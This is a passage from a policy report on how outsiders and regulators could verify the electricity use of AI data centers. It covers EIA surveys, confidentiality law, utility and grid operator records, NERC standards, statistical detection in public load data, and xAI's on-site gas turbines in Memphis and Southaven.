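Federal agencies need permission from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to send out a survey, and they normally have to invite public comments first. EIA obtained emergency clearance, which let it skip that step. The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in February, arguing that no emergency existed and that the survey would force them to hand over confidential information. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey and thought the plaintiffs were likely to win their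 argument that there was no emergency. On March 1, EIA agreed to withdraw the survey, destroy the answers it had received and start again with a normal comment period.

The case concerned EIA's shortcut and did not settle whether the agency may demand such data, but its authority to do so looks solid. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which Senator Warren's office cited in a March 2026 letter about data centers, lets the agency require information from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption", and a 100 MW data center surely qualifies.

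### Voluntary pilots, then Form EIA-872

EIA moved more slowly the second time, announcing three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026 (EIA, 2026), with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies that operate data centers in these areas and asked each to report on at least one data center. The topics included energy sources, electricity consumption, server metrics and cooling.

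The pilots tested the survey questions more than they measured energy use. A company could decline to take part or report only on its most favorable site. EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April letter that each respondent would get only some of the questions and that the answers would not be official statistics. It planned to finish a second round, in at least three more states, by the end of September. Its list of subjects includes on-site generation, which is particularly useful because a utility's sales figures leave it out.

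On November 27, EIA proposed a national version, Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey. It would cover every US data center designed for an IT load of at least 1 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and spend a total of 12,200 hours on it, just under nine hours each. The first survey, in 2027, would cover 2026. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒.

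EIA does not state in the Federal Register notice whether answering would be mandatory, or include the questions in the notice's text. The survey will probably be mandatory, since EIA called the pilots a step toward "a nationwide mandatory survey" in its letter to Warren and has now begun the public comment process it skipped in 2024. Comments are open until January 26, 2027, after which OMB still has to approve the form. Until then, a voluntary survey remains possible, and it would be much weaker evidence because an operator with something to hide could ignore it.

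EIA acknowledges in the notice that no existing source comprehensively measures electricity use at data centers, a gap that a mandatory survey would fill. The best-known national figures, such as the 176 TWh for 2023 that the Congressional Research Service cites from Berkeley Lab, come from models of how many servers exist and how heavily they are used. With measured totals, researchers could check those models, including the utilization rates and PUE values that Smith and colleagues had to assume with little data.

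The operators would still supply the answers, and nobody would read their meters for EIA. The agency could compare the answers with utilities' sales, and a false answer to a federal agency can be a crime.

### What the confidentiality law allows

EIA would publish the results of Form EIA-872 only in aggregate, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 (CIPSEA). This law lets a statistical agency promise respondents that it will use their answers only for statistics. The agency may not release answers in a form that could identify the respondent or give them to a regulator for use against the company, and it must refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for them. An employee who willfully breaks the promise faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

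A state total can reveal a company's electricity use even when names are removed. If a state had two large data centers, the owner of one could subtract its own use from the total and learn the other's. Agencies therefore withhold totals that cover too few respondents or in which one respondent accounts for most of the amount. Data centers vary so much in size that such withholding could be common. If 1,400 respondents shared the 192 TWh of 2024 equally, each would draw about 16 MW on average. The 100,000-chip site would draw nearly eight times that much, and Meta's planned campus about a hundred times. In a state with few data centers, one such campus might lead EIA to withhold the state's total.

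Researchers can sometimes apply to work with the individual answers to EIA's confidential surveys. In February, EIA (2026) proposed requiring applicants to take training, sign a non-disclosure agreement and affirm that they are US citizens, which would exclude foreign inspectors. The agency expects about 20 applicants a year.

CIPSEA would also restrict the US government's use of survey data under an international agreement. If Washington promised to report the electricity use of its declared facilities, it could not copy the figures from Form EIA-872 unless each operator consented or Congress passed a law that took precedence. This is because checking compliance is not a statistical purpose. The government could more simply collect the figures separately and tell operators from the start who would see them. That would preserve the survey's confidentiality, which is one of the main reasons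 companies answer honestly.

### BAAJA and the sales figures of utilities

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The act mainly concerns permits for energy and other infrastructure, but it also contains a clause on reporting by utilities, which sources describe slightly differently. Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the act's sponsors, says utilities will have to separately report the electricity they sell to data centers, according to a fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). 商傳媒 says the clause instructs EIA to revise Form 861 to cover sites with computing loads.

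On the first description, each utility would report one total for all its data centers. On the second, EIA might ask about each site. Even a single total could reveal how much power an individual facility uses, because EIA publishes Form 861 data for each utility, whereas it would publish the answers to Form EIA-872 only as part of larger totals. If a rural utility serves one data center, its total would be that site's purchases for the year, which give its average power from the grid. For a utility in northern Virginia with many data centers, the total would show only their combined purchases. The form would therefore reveal the most about the giant campuses that companies are building in remote places, where land and power are available. EIA may decide to withhold totals that reveal a single site's use, and how it treats them will probably matter more to an outside analyst than anything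 in Form EIA-872.

Besides leaving out on-site generation, the clause requires a utility to decide which of its customers are data centers, which is easy for a purpose-built campus but harder for servers inside a factory. EIA needs time to revise the form and collect a full year of data, so the first figures are unlikely before 2028.

Congress may also change who counts as a data center. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Senate passed an amendment, S. 5848, on the day Trump signed the act, and that the House will probably vote on it on December 8. The amendment would exempt sites that primarily provide internet access or other communications services from paying for some grid upgrades. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, thinks the exemption might extend to cloud computing and services such as ChatGPT.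 The exemption concerns costs, but if EIA used the same definition for Form 861, the survey could miss much of the AI industry.

The grid operator PJM will have a record closer to what a verifier needs. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) describes PJM's July proposal for a list of large customers whose power it could cut during shortages. FERC rejected most of the curtailment plan but seems to have kept the registry. 商傳媒 reports that FERC approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more. The entries would concern individual customers, but they would be for PJM's use, and nothing suggests that PJM will publish them.

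### Should each site's electricity use be public?

The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced in late October, would have EIA collect and publish information about existing and proposed data centers. Operators would have to disclose who owns each facility, how much energy and water it uses and whether its owner has signed non-disclosure agreements with public officials. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) puts the maximum fine for missing or misleading reports at $1 million a day. Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, although Vindman could introduce it again.

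*Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for mandatory reporting by individual facilities. It compares today with the energy shortages of the 1970s, when Congress created EIA's predecessors because the government lacked basic facts about energy. The public has an interest in disclosure because utilities are now spending billions of dollars to serve data centers. If the load turns out smaller than planned, other customers may pay for the unused equipment, and they cannot foresee this from a redacted contract.

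Companies object that electricity use is a trade secret. A competitor that knew a site's annual energy use could estimate how full the buildings were and how fast the company was adding computers. For a firm that rents out computing power, the figure could also reveal how much its customers were buying. The objection is fair for monthly figures published promptly, but weaker for an annual figure published ten months after the year ends, when an expanding site may have changed a lot. Companies also choose to announce the size of some campuses, as Meta did in Louisiana. The contract price is probably more sensitive than the megawatts, and a regulator can publish the megawatts without it.

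The security objection to a public list is that it would help someone choose a target, but annual consumption figures would add little to what an attacker can already learn. In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power. The attacker needed to know only where the equipment was, which anyone can see from the road. Diagrams of a site's electrical connections and second-by-second readings would help an attacker more, and there is a good case for keeping those secret.

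The United States might also hesitate to publish information about its AI industry while its rivals publish nothing, because it could instead offer that information in exchange for similar figures from China. I expect officials in Washington to take this objection more seriously than the other two, even though foreign intelligence services can already estimate the size of the largest campuses.

The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) describes a proposed EU rating scheme for individual data centers with more than 500 kW of IT capacity. Each would display a label covering its energy and water use, with the first labels due in 2027. The labels are meant for comparing sites' efficiency, so they may not include the total consumption that a verifier would want. American regulators could adapt the idea by publishing each site's average annual power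 use as a range, such as 100 to 200 MW. Competitors could learn little from so wide a range about how many computers a company had added in a year, but it would still distinguish the 100,000-chip site from a campus ten times its size.

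## Readings from the transmission network

Grid operators measure the transmission network continuously, because supply and demand have to match from moment to moment and a customer drawing 150 MW is large enough to affect the balance. Annual sales reports, by contrast, describe a site's electricity use months after the fact. No one outside the companies that run AI facilities has more detailed evidence of how much power the facilities use than grid operators do, but very little of it becomes public.

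### How a control room sees a large load

Most of an operator's information comes through a control system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from substations every few seconds. At a substation that serves a data center, these readings typically include the power on each line, the voltage and the position of each circuit breaker. An operator can see how the site's power draw changes during the day and use stored readings to track its growth over months.

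SCADA is too slow to capture the fastest changes. During a training run, thousands of servers repeatedly compute and then exchange results, and the site's power can rise and fall with each cycle. Readings taken every five seconds can only resolve cycles longer than ten seconds. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures voltage and current 30 or 60 times a second and stamps each reading with satellite time, so engineers can line up records from substations hundreds of miles apart. Utilities put PMUs at important substations but not at every large customer.

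Fault recorders sample even faster. They measure the electrical waveform itself and save the detailed record when something unusual happens, such as a sudden voltage drop.

| Source | Typical rate | What it can show about a site |
|---|---|---|
| SCADA | Every 2 to 10 seconds | Power drawn from the grid, and its growth |
| PMU | 30 or 60 times a second | Rapid swings in power |
| Fault recorder | Thousands of times a second, for a short period | How the site's equipment reacts to a disturbance |
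| State estimator | Every few minutes or faster | The site's draw, checked against nearby readings |

The last row is a calculation. Readings from different meters never agree exactly, because each has a small error and they don't all arrive at the same moment. State estimation software finds the set of voltages and power flows that obeys the laws of electricity and fits all the readings best. It usually does so by minimizing

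sum of [(reading − estimate) ÷ typical error of that meter]²

so that accurate meters count for more.

Suppose two lines feed a substation whose only customer is a data center. The meters on the lines read 90 MW and 65 MW, and the customer's meter reads 150 MW. If losses are negligible, the power going in has to equal the power going out, but the readings differ by 5 MW. If the three meters are equally accurate, the best fit moves each reading by a third of the difference. The estimates become 88.3 MW and 63.3 MW for the lines and 151.7 MW for the data center.

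The same calculation makes tampering harder. If someone altered the customer's meter to read 100 MW, the lines would still bring in about 155 MW, and the software would flag a 55 MW mismatch. Three readings alone aren't enough to identify which meter is wrong, but readings from the far ends of the two lines normally would be. To hide 50 MW, a data center's owner would have to alter the grid company's equipment in several places. The check fails if the grid company takes part in the deception, and it doesn't detect power generated on site.

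### What reaches the public

Operators treat a single customer's readings as confidential and restrict detailed network data that could help an attacker, but they publish totals for large areas. PJM releases hourly load for each utility's zone, and ERCOT does the same for eight weather zones in Texas. ERCOT (2024) put the large load operating in the Far West Texas zone at about 1,950 MW across many customers.

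Local prices are also public. In the wholesale markets that PJM and ERCOT run, electricity costs more in some places than in others because a congested line can keep cheap power from reaching customers. Suppose a line can bring 500 MW into an area at $30 per MWh, and any further supply comes from a local plant at $70. If a new 150 MW data center raises the area's demand from 450 MW to 600 MW, the line fills up and the local price rises to $70. If demand had started at 300 MW, the same data center would not have changed the price. A price rise can therefore suggest where a large customer has arrived, but it is a poor measure of the customer's size, and a line outage or a new factory could have the same effect.

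Grid companies occasionally release something more specific, usually after an accident. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented PJM's readings from a disturbance in Virginia, together with slides from Dominion, the local utility. Dominion gave the maximum load of four "pockets" of data centers:

| Pocket | Maximum load |
|---|---|
| Loudoun County | 4,247.6 MW |
| Prince William County | 2,186.2 MW |
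| Mecklenburg | 519 MW |
| East Richmond | 383.8 MW |

The first two pockets contain so many companies' buildings that an analyst can learn little about any one of them from the figures. Mecklenburg, by contrast, is a rural county where Microsoft has a large campus, so 519 MW is probably a fair upper limit for that campus's peak draw from the grid. An analyst could not have worked out that limit from Dominion's zonal load, which peaked at 25,192 MW in the summer of 2026. The pockets peaked at different times, so the sum of their peaks, 7,337 MW, is more than they ever drew at once.

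### The load loss of July 2024

Accidents can also reveal how data centers are built. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States and caused a short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review* omits the location, but PJM places it in Dominion's zone. Protective equipment disconnected the line, then tried three times from each end to reconnect it in case the problem had cleared. The problem persisted, resulting in six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one pulled the local voltage down to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds.

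Over the same period, about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared because data centers switched themselves to their backup systems, not because the utility disconnected them. The drop in demand raised the grid's frequency from the normal 60 hertz (Hz) to 60.047 Hz. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, traced the loss to about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations. Losses at individual points ranged from 2 to 85 MW and averaged about 25 MW. A large campus may have several connection points, so these figures are not necessarily the sizes of whole facilities.

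The way each load fell and recovered gave engineers evidence about the equipment inside. NERC describes three typical patterns:

- With a battery UPS, the load leaves the grid during the voltage dip and returns soon after the voltage recovers.
- With a rotary UPS, which uses a flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts, the load leaves at once and stays away until staff switch it back.
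- Some data centers count voltage dips. If there are typically three within a minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until staff reconnect it.

The third pattern explains most of what happened. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW, or 84% of the total, left the grid then. Bauer's slides show that NERC's engineers were puzzled when the load failed to return, and they learned about the counting scheme only after speaking to data center owners and their trade association. An inspector with only the recordings could have seen that most of the load left at the third dip and did not return, but might have had to guess why.

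The episode also shows that low readings can be misleading. The 1,260 MW load stayed off the grid for hours while backup systems powered the computers. If it was off the grid for four hours, the grid's records would miss about 5,000 MWh of electricity use. A SCADA reading near zero shows that a site is drawing almost no power from the grid, but its computers may still be running on backup power.

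The size of a loss also isn't a reliable measure of a site's total demand. ERCOT found that similar voltage dips in Texas removed very different shares of each site's load. A 100 MW site that moves only its most sensitive equipment to backup might lose 30 MW, so an analyst who saw only the loss would badly underestimate the site's demand. The grid operator can avoid this error because it has the site's reading from just before the dip.

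### Three figures for one disturbance

The disturbance that Wharton described was much larger. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a wire came loose on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia, and data centers again moved to backup power. PJM and Dominion measured the loss in different ways:

| Measurement | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load across all of PJM | 99,984 MW | 96,205 MW | 3,779 MW |
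| Load in Dominion's zone | 17,448 MW | 13,579 MW | 3,869 MW |
| Dominion's two separate drops, added together | | | 4,069 MW |

The highest figure is about 8% above the lowest. Some difference is expected, because millions of other customers also change their use from minute to minute, and a few data centers may have returned to the grid before others left it. The times agree less closely. PJM's load had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 7:56:45, but Dominion puts its second drop, of 1,099 MW, almost a minute later. Dominion calls its findings preliminary, and the two companies may have used clocks or data feeds that do not quite match. An inspector comparing SCADA records from two companies should expect mismatches like this, and satellite-timed PMU readings would help resolve them.

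Dominion also found from the recordings that one data center had fed current back into the short circuit. A generator or battery system could do this, and large motors can do it briefly. The current alone would therefore not prove that the site had its own power plant, but it would give an inspector a reason to ask for the site's electrical diagram.

### What NERC asked utilities to collect

These events worried NERC because operators had planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant but not of so much demand. NERC first surveyed utilities and found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. Several requests in NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) would also interest someone trying to verify how much power an AI facility uses.

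NERC asks transmission planners to collect the minimum and maximum power that each site expects to draw in each season, with a schedule for any growth. They should also find out how fast the site's demand can rise or fall and when it will use on-site generation. The site would have to state its purpose, such as AI training, inference (running a finished model to answer users' queries), ordinary data storage or cryptocurrency mining. If it has several, the planner may ask for the percentage for each.

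Planners should also ask how much of the site's demand comes from its IT equipment at different levels of load. This is the inverse of PUE:

PUE = 1 ÷ IT share of total demand

If a site reports that IT equipment uses 80% of its power (a PUE of 1.25), a reading of 150 MW at the point of interconnection would mean an IT load of 120 MW. If the site doesn't report this share, an analyst would have to assume a PUE.

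The stated purpose would be more useful if utilities kept it up to date. NERC wants the site's effect on the grid to be reviewed again whenever its use changes significantly, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. An inspector could then compare the declared use with how the site's power use varies. The comparison would be suggestive at best, for the reasons given earlier about batteries and deliberately wasted computation.

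Most of this information would come from the facility's owner. NERC would have utilities check some of it when a site first connects, through no-load and full-load tests where possible. A full-load test would be excellent evidence of the equipment installed that day. If the owner added a building a year later, the result would be out of date until someone repeated the test.

NERC also asks the companies that own transmission lines to install fault recorders at data centers or get access to existing ones. It wants the recorders to run continuously at a lower resolution and to record disturbances in detail. An inspector could learn much more from the continuous record than from SCADA about how a site behaves on an ordinary day.

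But none of these measures is mandatory. The utilities had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalize them for declining to adopt the measures. The reports contain little about individual data centers because NERC mainly asked how much work each measure would take, whether the utility already did it and, if not, when it planned to start. FERC receives an anonymized summary.

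### From an alert to enforceable standards

NERC can enforce its reliability standards, unlike its alerts, but only against companies on its register. Data center owners were not registered in August 2026, as PJM noted after the Virginia disturbance, so NERC had to create a new category of registered company as well as new rules.

NERC's first draft, in April, covered sites with a connected load of at least 20 MW, including at least 1 MW of computing load, at a single point of interconnection of 60 kV or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). NERC changed the plan on August 19. The new draft raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV and split the category into owners and operators, since one company may own a building that another runs, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026).

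The higher thresholds leave out many smaller data centers but would still cover the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example, which draws 153 MW. The August draft also adds up a site's demand across "one or more points of connection", so an owner could not avoid registration by taking 45 MW through each of three lines. An owner might still avoid it by calling neighboring buildings separate sites, depending on how NERC applied its definition.

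NERC (2026) lists three proposed standards that accompany the registration rules. The first covers connection studies and modeling data, overlapping with much of the May alert. The second covers operational data and communications, and the third covers protection and disturbance monitoring. If FERC approves them, utilities should have more uniform records of large AI sites, and owners who refuse to provide required data could face penalties. FERC's authority over reliability extends to Texas, so the standards would apply there too, unlike FERC's June orders on connecting large loads.

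FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued in July, gave NERC until December 31 to file the standards and registration rules. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October with the 50 MW and 100 kV thresholds (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). FERC still has to approve it. Texas RE (2026), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, expected approval in the first quarter of 2027. Companies will probably get some time to comply after that.

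A second group of standards will follow. NERC must send FERC a work plan by March 1, 2027, and next year it expects to set minimum requirements for staying connected during voltage dips. If data centers meet them, events like those in Virginia will become smaller and rarer. That will help the grid, but analysts will lose an occasional source of information about backup systems.

### What PJM's registry would contain

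PJM's proposed registry of large customers is closer to a list of AI facilities. It would cover existing as well as new loads, according to the American Public Power Association. POWER's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* gives the threshold as 50 MW of peak demand at one electrical site. In some arrangements, PJM would count affiliated facilities within a mile as one site, which would make it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a campus.

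Each entry would give the site's location, start date, peak demand, planned growth and backup generation, along with any new power supply the owner had arranged. These fields would help an inspector by putting planned and current demand in one place. The customers' utilities would supply most of this information. Utilities can check peak demand against their own meters, but they depend on the customer for future growth and perhaps for details of the backup generators. The registry does not appear to include regular readings of actual use, so an inspector would need SCADA or billing data to find the average power.

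PJM (2026) would open the registry to state and federal regulators, utilities and its own market monitor, with protective orders where necessary. The public would see only totals. The registry seems to have remained in place after FERC's October ruling, so it is probably further along than NERC's rules, although it covers only one region.

A foreign inspector would need permission to see either record. The US government could supply a few fields from an existing registry more easily than it could build a new reporting system. Utilities would also have compiled the entries for reasons unrelated to the agreement. China's grid companies hold similar readings, but an outsider is even less likely to see them.

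### Could an outsider find a site in public data?

Without access to these records, an analyst might look for a new data center in the hourly load of a whole zone. Suppose a site drawing a steady 150 MW opens in a zone with an average load of 20,000 MW. The analyst has years of earlier data and a model that predicts the zone's load from the weather, the hour and the day of the week. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 400 MW, or 2% of the average load, so the site is far too small to stand out in a single hour.

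Averaging helps, because errors in different hours partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in an average over *n* hours, known as the standard error, is

400 MW ÷ √n

A common test for a real change is whether it exceeds three standard errors. The analyst therefore needs

3 × 400 ÷ √n = 150, so n = (1,200 ÷ 150)² = 64 hours.

The 64-hour estimate is too optimistic. With that much data, the expected change only just reaches the test's threshold, so random error would push the result below it half the time. For a 95% chance of detecting the site, the expected change has to be about 4.65 standard errors, which takes 154 hours of data.

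Hourly errors are also far from independent. If the model underestimates demand at 2 p.m. on a humid day, it will probably do so again at 3 p.m. When each hour's error has a correlation of *r* with the next and the correlation fades steadily after that, *n* hours contain roughly as much information as

n × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

independent hours. With a correlation of 0.9, the analyst needs 19 times as much data.

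| Assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, 50% chance of detection | 64 hours |
| Independent errors, 95% chance | 154 hours |
| Correlation of 0.9, 50% chance | 1,216 hours, or 51 days |
| Correlation of 0.9, 95% chance | About 2,900 hours, or four months |

These figures assume a long and stable baseline. If the analyst had only an equally short period from before the opening, each would double.

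Over four months, changes in demand elsewhere in the zone become a serious problem. If that demand grows by 2% a year, it rises by 400 MW annually and about 130 MW in four months, nearly as much as the site itself uses. The model can allow for growth, but an error in the assumed growth rate could easily hide the site or falsely indicate one. Northern Virginia would be especially difficult because much of the growth there comes from other data centers.

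False alarms are also more likely when the analyst doesn't know where and when to look. Testing a known site's opening date takes one comparison, while searching 20 zones every week for a year takes 1,040. With a threshold of three standard errors, chance alone would produce about 1.4 false alarms in that search. A real alarm would show only that demand had risen by about 150 MW somewhere in the zone, and the cause could be an AI facility, a steelworks or two smaller customers.

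A much larger campus would be easier to detect if it switched on all at once. The average draw estimated earlier for the first stage of Meta's Louisiana campus, 1,600 MW, is four times the model's typical error in a single hour. But companies usually bring buildings into service in stages. If this campus came online in ten steps of 160 MW, each step would be about as hard to detect as the 150 MW site, and the full load would build up over years while other demand was also growing.

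Sudden changes also affect the frequency of the whole interconnected grid, which anyone can measure at an ordinary wall outlet. The University of Tennessee runs a network of sensors that do this and uses the arrival times of a disturbance to estimate where it began. This works much better for accidents than for single data centers. In the two Virginia events, losses of about 1,500 and 3,800 MW raised the frequency by roughly 0.047 and 0.092 Hz. At the same ratios, a 150 MW site that stopped suddenly would raise it by about 0.004 or 0.005 Hz, less than the grid's ordinary fluctuations.

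Another approach is to measure power quality, because data center equipment can distort the smooth wave of an alternating current and sensors in nearby homes may pick this up. Bloomberg's *AI Needs So Much Power, It's Making Yours Worse* (2024) compared readings from Whisker Labs home sensors with the locations of known data centers. More than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles of significant data center activity. This is evidence of an association, but Bloomberg did not use the sensors to find data centers it didn't already know about. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 7,850 square miles and may contain factories, solar farms and old utility equipment that also distort the current.

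## On-site generation that grid records miss

Connection requests, utility filings and transmission readings largely miss the electricity a data center generates for itself. American data centers used to keep generators almost entirely for emergencies. Some now run them all day, because a trailer-mounted gas turbine can arrive years before a utility can supply the same power.

### What the grid meter reads in four arrangements

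Most data centers have generators only for backup, so the grid meter records nearly everything they use. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, describes a draft Mississippi permit for a developer called AVAIO Digital, covering 50 diesel engines of 3 MW each. Each engine could run for 100 hours a year for maintenance, which would generate at most

150 MW × 100 hours = 15,000 MWh.

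That is about 1.4% of what the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example uses in a year. Emergency running would have no limit, and Harress notes that the draft does not clearly define an emergency. But the 50 engines together would burn about 250,000 gallons of diesel a day, and the nearly 30 large tanker trucks needed to deliver it each day would be easy to notice.

Other sites run temporary generators while they wait for a grid connection. A Virginia utility told Vantage Data Centers that it could not connect one of Vantage's sites for many years, according to *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, a newsletter from Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Vantage brought in eight gas turbines and has run the site entirely on them since September 2025. The utility's readings will be zero until it connects the site and will then jump to the site's full demand. An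 analyst who took that jump as the site's opening would date the opening far too late.

Permanent generators can also run in parallel with the grid. The meter then records only the difference:

grid reading = site's demand − on-site generation

If the 100,000-chip site uses 153 MW and generates 100 MW of it, the grid meter reads 53 MW. The utility might still notice the on-site generation, because the reading rises to 153 MW when the generators stop for repairs, and the owner will probably have contracted for enough capacity to cover this. A site that normally takes 53 MW under a contract for 160 MW has either a lot of unused space or its own power plant.

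An islanded facility has no grid connection, so it has no grid meter. It also needs more spare generators than other sites because it cannot draw backup power from the grid, so its installed capacity may be well above the power it uses.

| Arrangement | What the grid meter records | Reading for a 153 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Backup only | All use except during tests and outages | 153 MW |
| Temporary generation before connection | Nothing or part of the use, then all of it | 0 MW, later 153 MW |
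| Permanent generation in parallel | Use minus generation | 53 MW if the site generates 100 MW |
| Islanded | There is no meter | None |

### How much capacity is planned, ordered and running

Cleanview reviewed permits, regulatory filings and satellite images to find out how many data centers with their own power plants developers are really building. Its figures, which are cumulative, exclude ordinary backup generators:

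| Status | Total capacity |
|---|---|
| Built in the previous 18 months (four sites) | 2 GW |
| Expected by the end of 2026, with six more sites nearly complete | 3 GW |
| End of 2027, if many projects run late | 5 GW |
| End of 2027, if every project with a signed tenant is on time | 13 GW |

2 GW of on-site generation could supply at most 17.5 TWh a year, about 9% of what Smith and colleagues estimate American data centers used in 2024. National totals based on grid records are therefore not far off yet, but an estimate for one of these four sites could be completely wrong.

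Plans for on-site generation are much less certain. Fermi America, a developer, says its Project Matador is under construction, but Cleanview saw no noticeable activity there for months in satellite images. The project also has no tenant. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for one of OpenAI's planned Stargate campuses, which was to have a 2.45 GW plant.

Cleanview gives no total for equipment that developers have ordered, and individual announcements aren't enough to calculate one. The data center developer Crusoe announced in December 2025 that it had ordered 29 turbines totaling 1.21 GW from Boom Supersonic, a passenger jet designer. An order of that size could serve one campus or several, and delivery may be years away. Manufacturers also take deposits to reserve production slots, but a deposit is weaker evidence than a firm order. Adding orders to the planned projects would count many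 megawatts twice.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

About 1.5 GW of the 2 GW that Cleanview found belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI. Its first large data center, Colossus 1, opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, before the grid could fully supply it, so the company used gas turbines for the rest. The site later drew 150 MW from the grid, according to ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*.

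Outsiders learned the number of turbines at xAI's Colossus site from aerial photographs. xAI had applied for a county permit for 15, but the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the turbines, commissioned photographs in the spring of 2025 and counted 35, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. Thermal images showed that 33 were hot. The center still refers to "at least 35" turbines at the site, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The county granted the permit for 15 in July 2025. Opponents appealed, and the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot that December, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous online timeline.

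xAI put the power plant for its second data center, Colossus 2, in another state. The turbines burn gas in Southaven, Mississippi, and the electricity crosses the state line to Memphis, as Gaffney explains in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. An analyst who searched Tennessee's records for a power plant at Colossus 2 would have been looking in the wrong place. An analyst who searched Mississippi's would have needed to know the name of the xAI subsidiary that runs the plant, MZX Tech.

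The turbines also had no air permit. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that they did not need one, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

The number of turbines grew quickly, and the public learned about it from lawsuits and leaked or released correspondence. The first and third counts below come from court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and the second comes from the complaint that the civil rights group NAACP (2026) filed in April. The fourth comes from Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026), and the last from the Mississippi Commission on Environmental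 Quality's *Agreed Order* with MZX Tech.

| Date | Turbines in Southaven | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | Court filings |
| December 2025 | 27 | NAACP complaint |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| Mid-July 2026 | 59 | Correspondence between regulators and xAI's representatives |
| July 30, 2026 | 69 | State order |

Stanciuc contrasts the 59 turbines with the 27 that xAI acknowledged in January. The NAACP also counted 27 for December, so xAI's figure may well have been right at the time. But no regular public record showed the number more than doubling over the next six months.

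The turbines are easy to count in satellite images. Each is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, so it would span about 60 pixels in an image with half-meter pixels. The black fence fabric that hides the plant from the road doesn't block the view from above. Cleanview commissioned images that showed nearly 60 turbines across xAI's two sites.

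Turning a turbine count into megawatts is harder. The NAACP's complaint gives the first 27 turbines a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, or about 18 MW each. Gaffney puts the plant's capacity in July 2026 at about 1,775 MW, or nearly 26 MW for each of its 69 turbines. An analyst who counted 69 turbines and assumed they were all like the first 27 would have estimated 1,265 MW, 29% below Gaffney's figure.

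The company says it will remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027, according to Memphis Flyer. The July order lets 13 run past the original 12-month limit, according to Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. At the end of August, the company said it had shut down 11 (Bennett 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*), which would have left 58 if it had added none.

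A permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines will replace them. Mississippi's permit board approved it in March 2026, and opponents appealed in April (Southern Environmental Law Center, *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi*, 2026). The board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026). By early November the company was also using eight converted jet engines under state permits (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*).

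The permanent plant will be about a third smaller than the temporary one was in July, even though the campus is growing. Harress quotes Musk as expecting one more data center there to be running by the end of November and another in December. Either the campus never needed all 1,775 MW or it will need power from somewhere else, perhaps the grid, and we can't tell which from the turbine counts.

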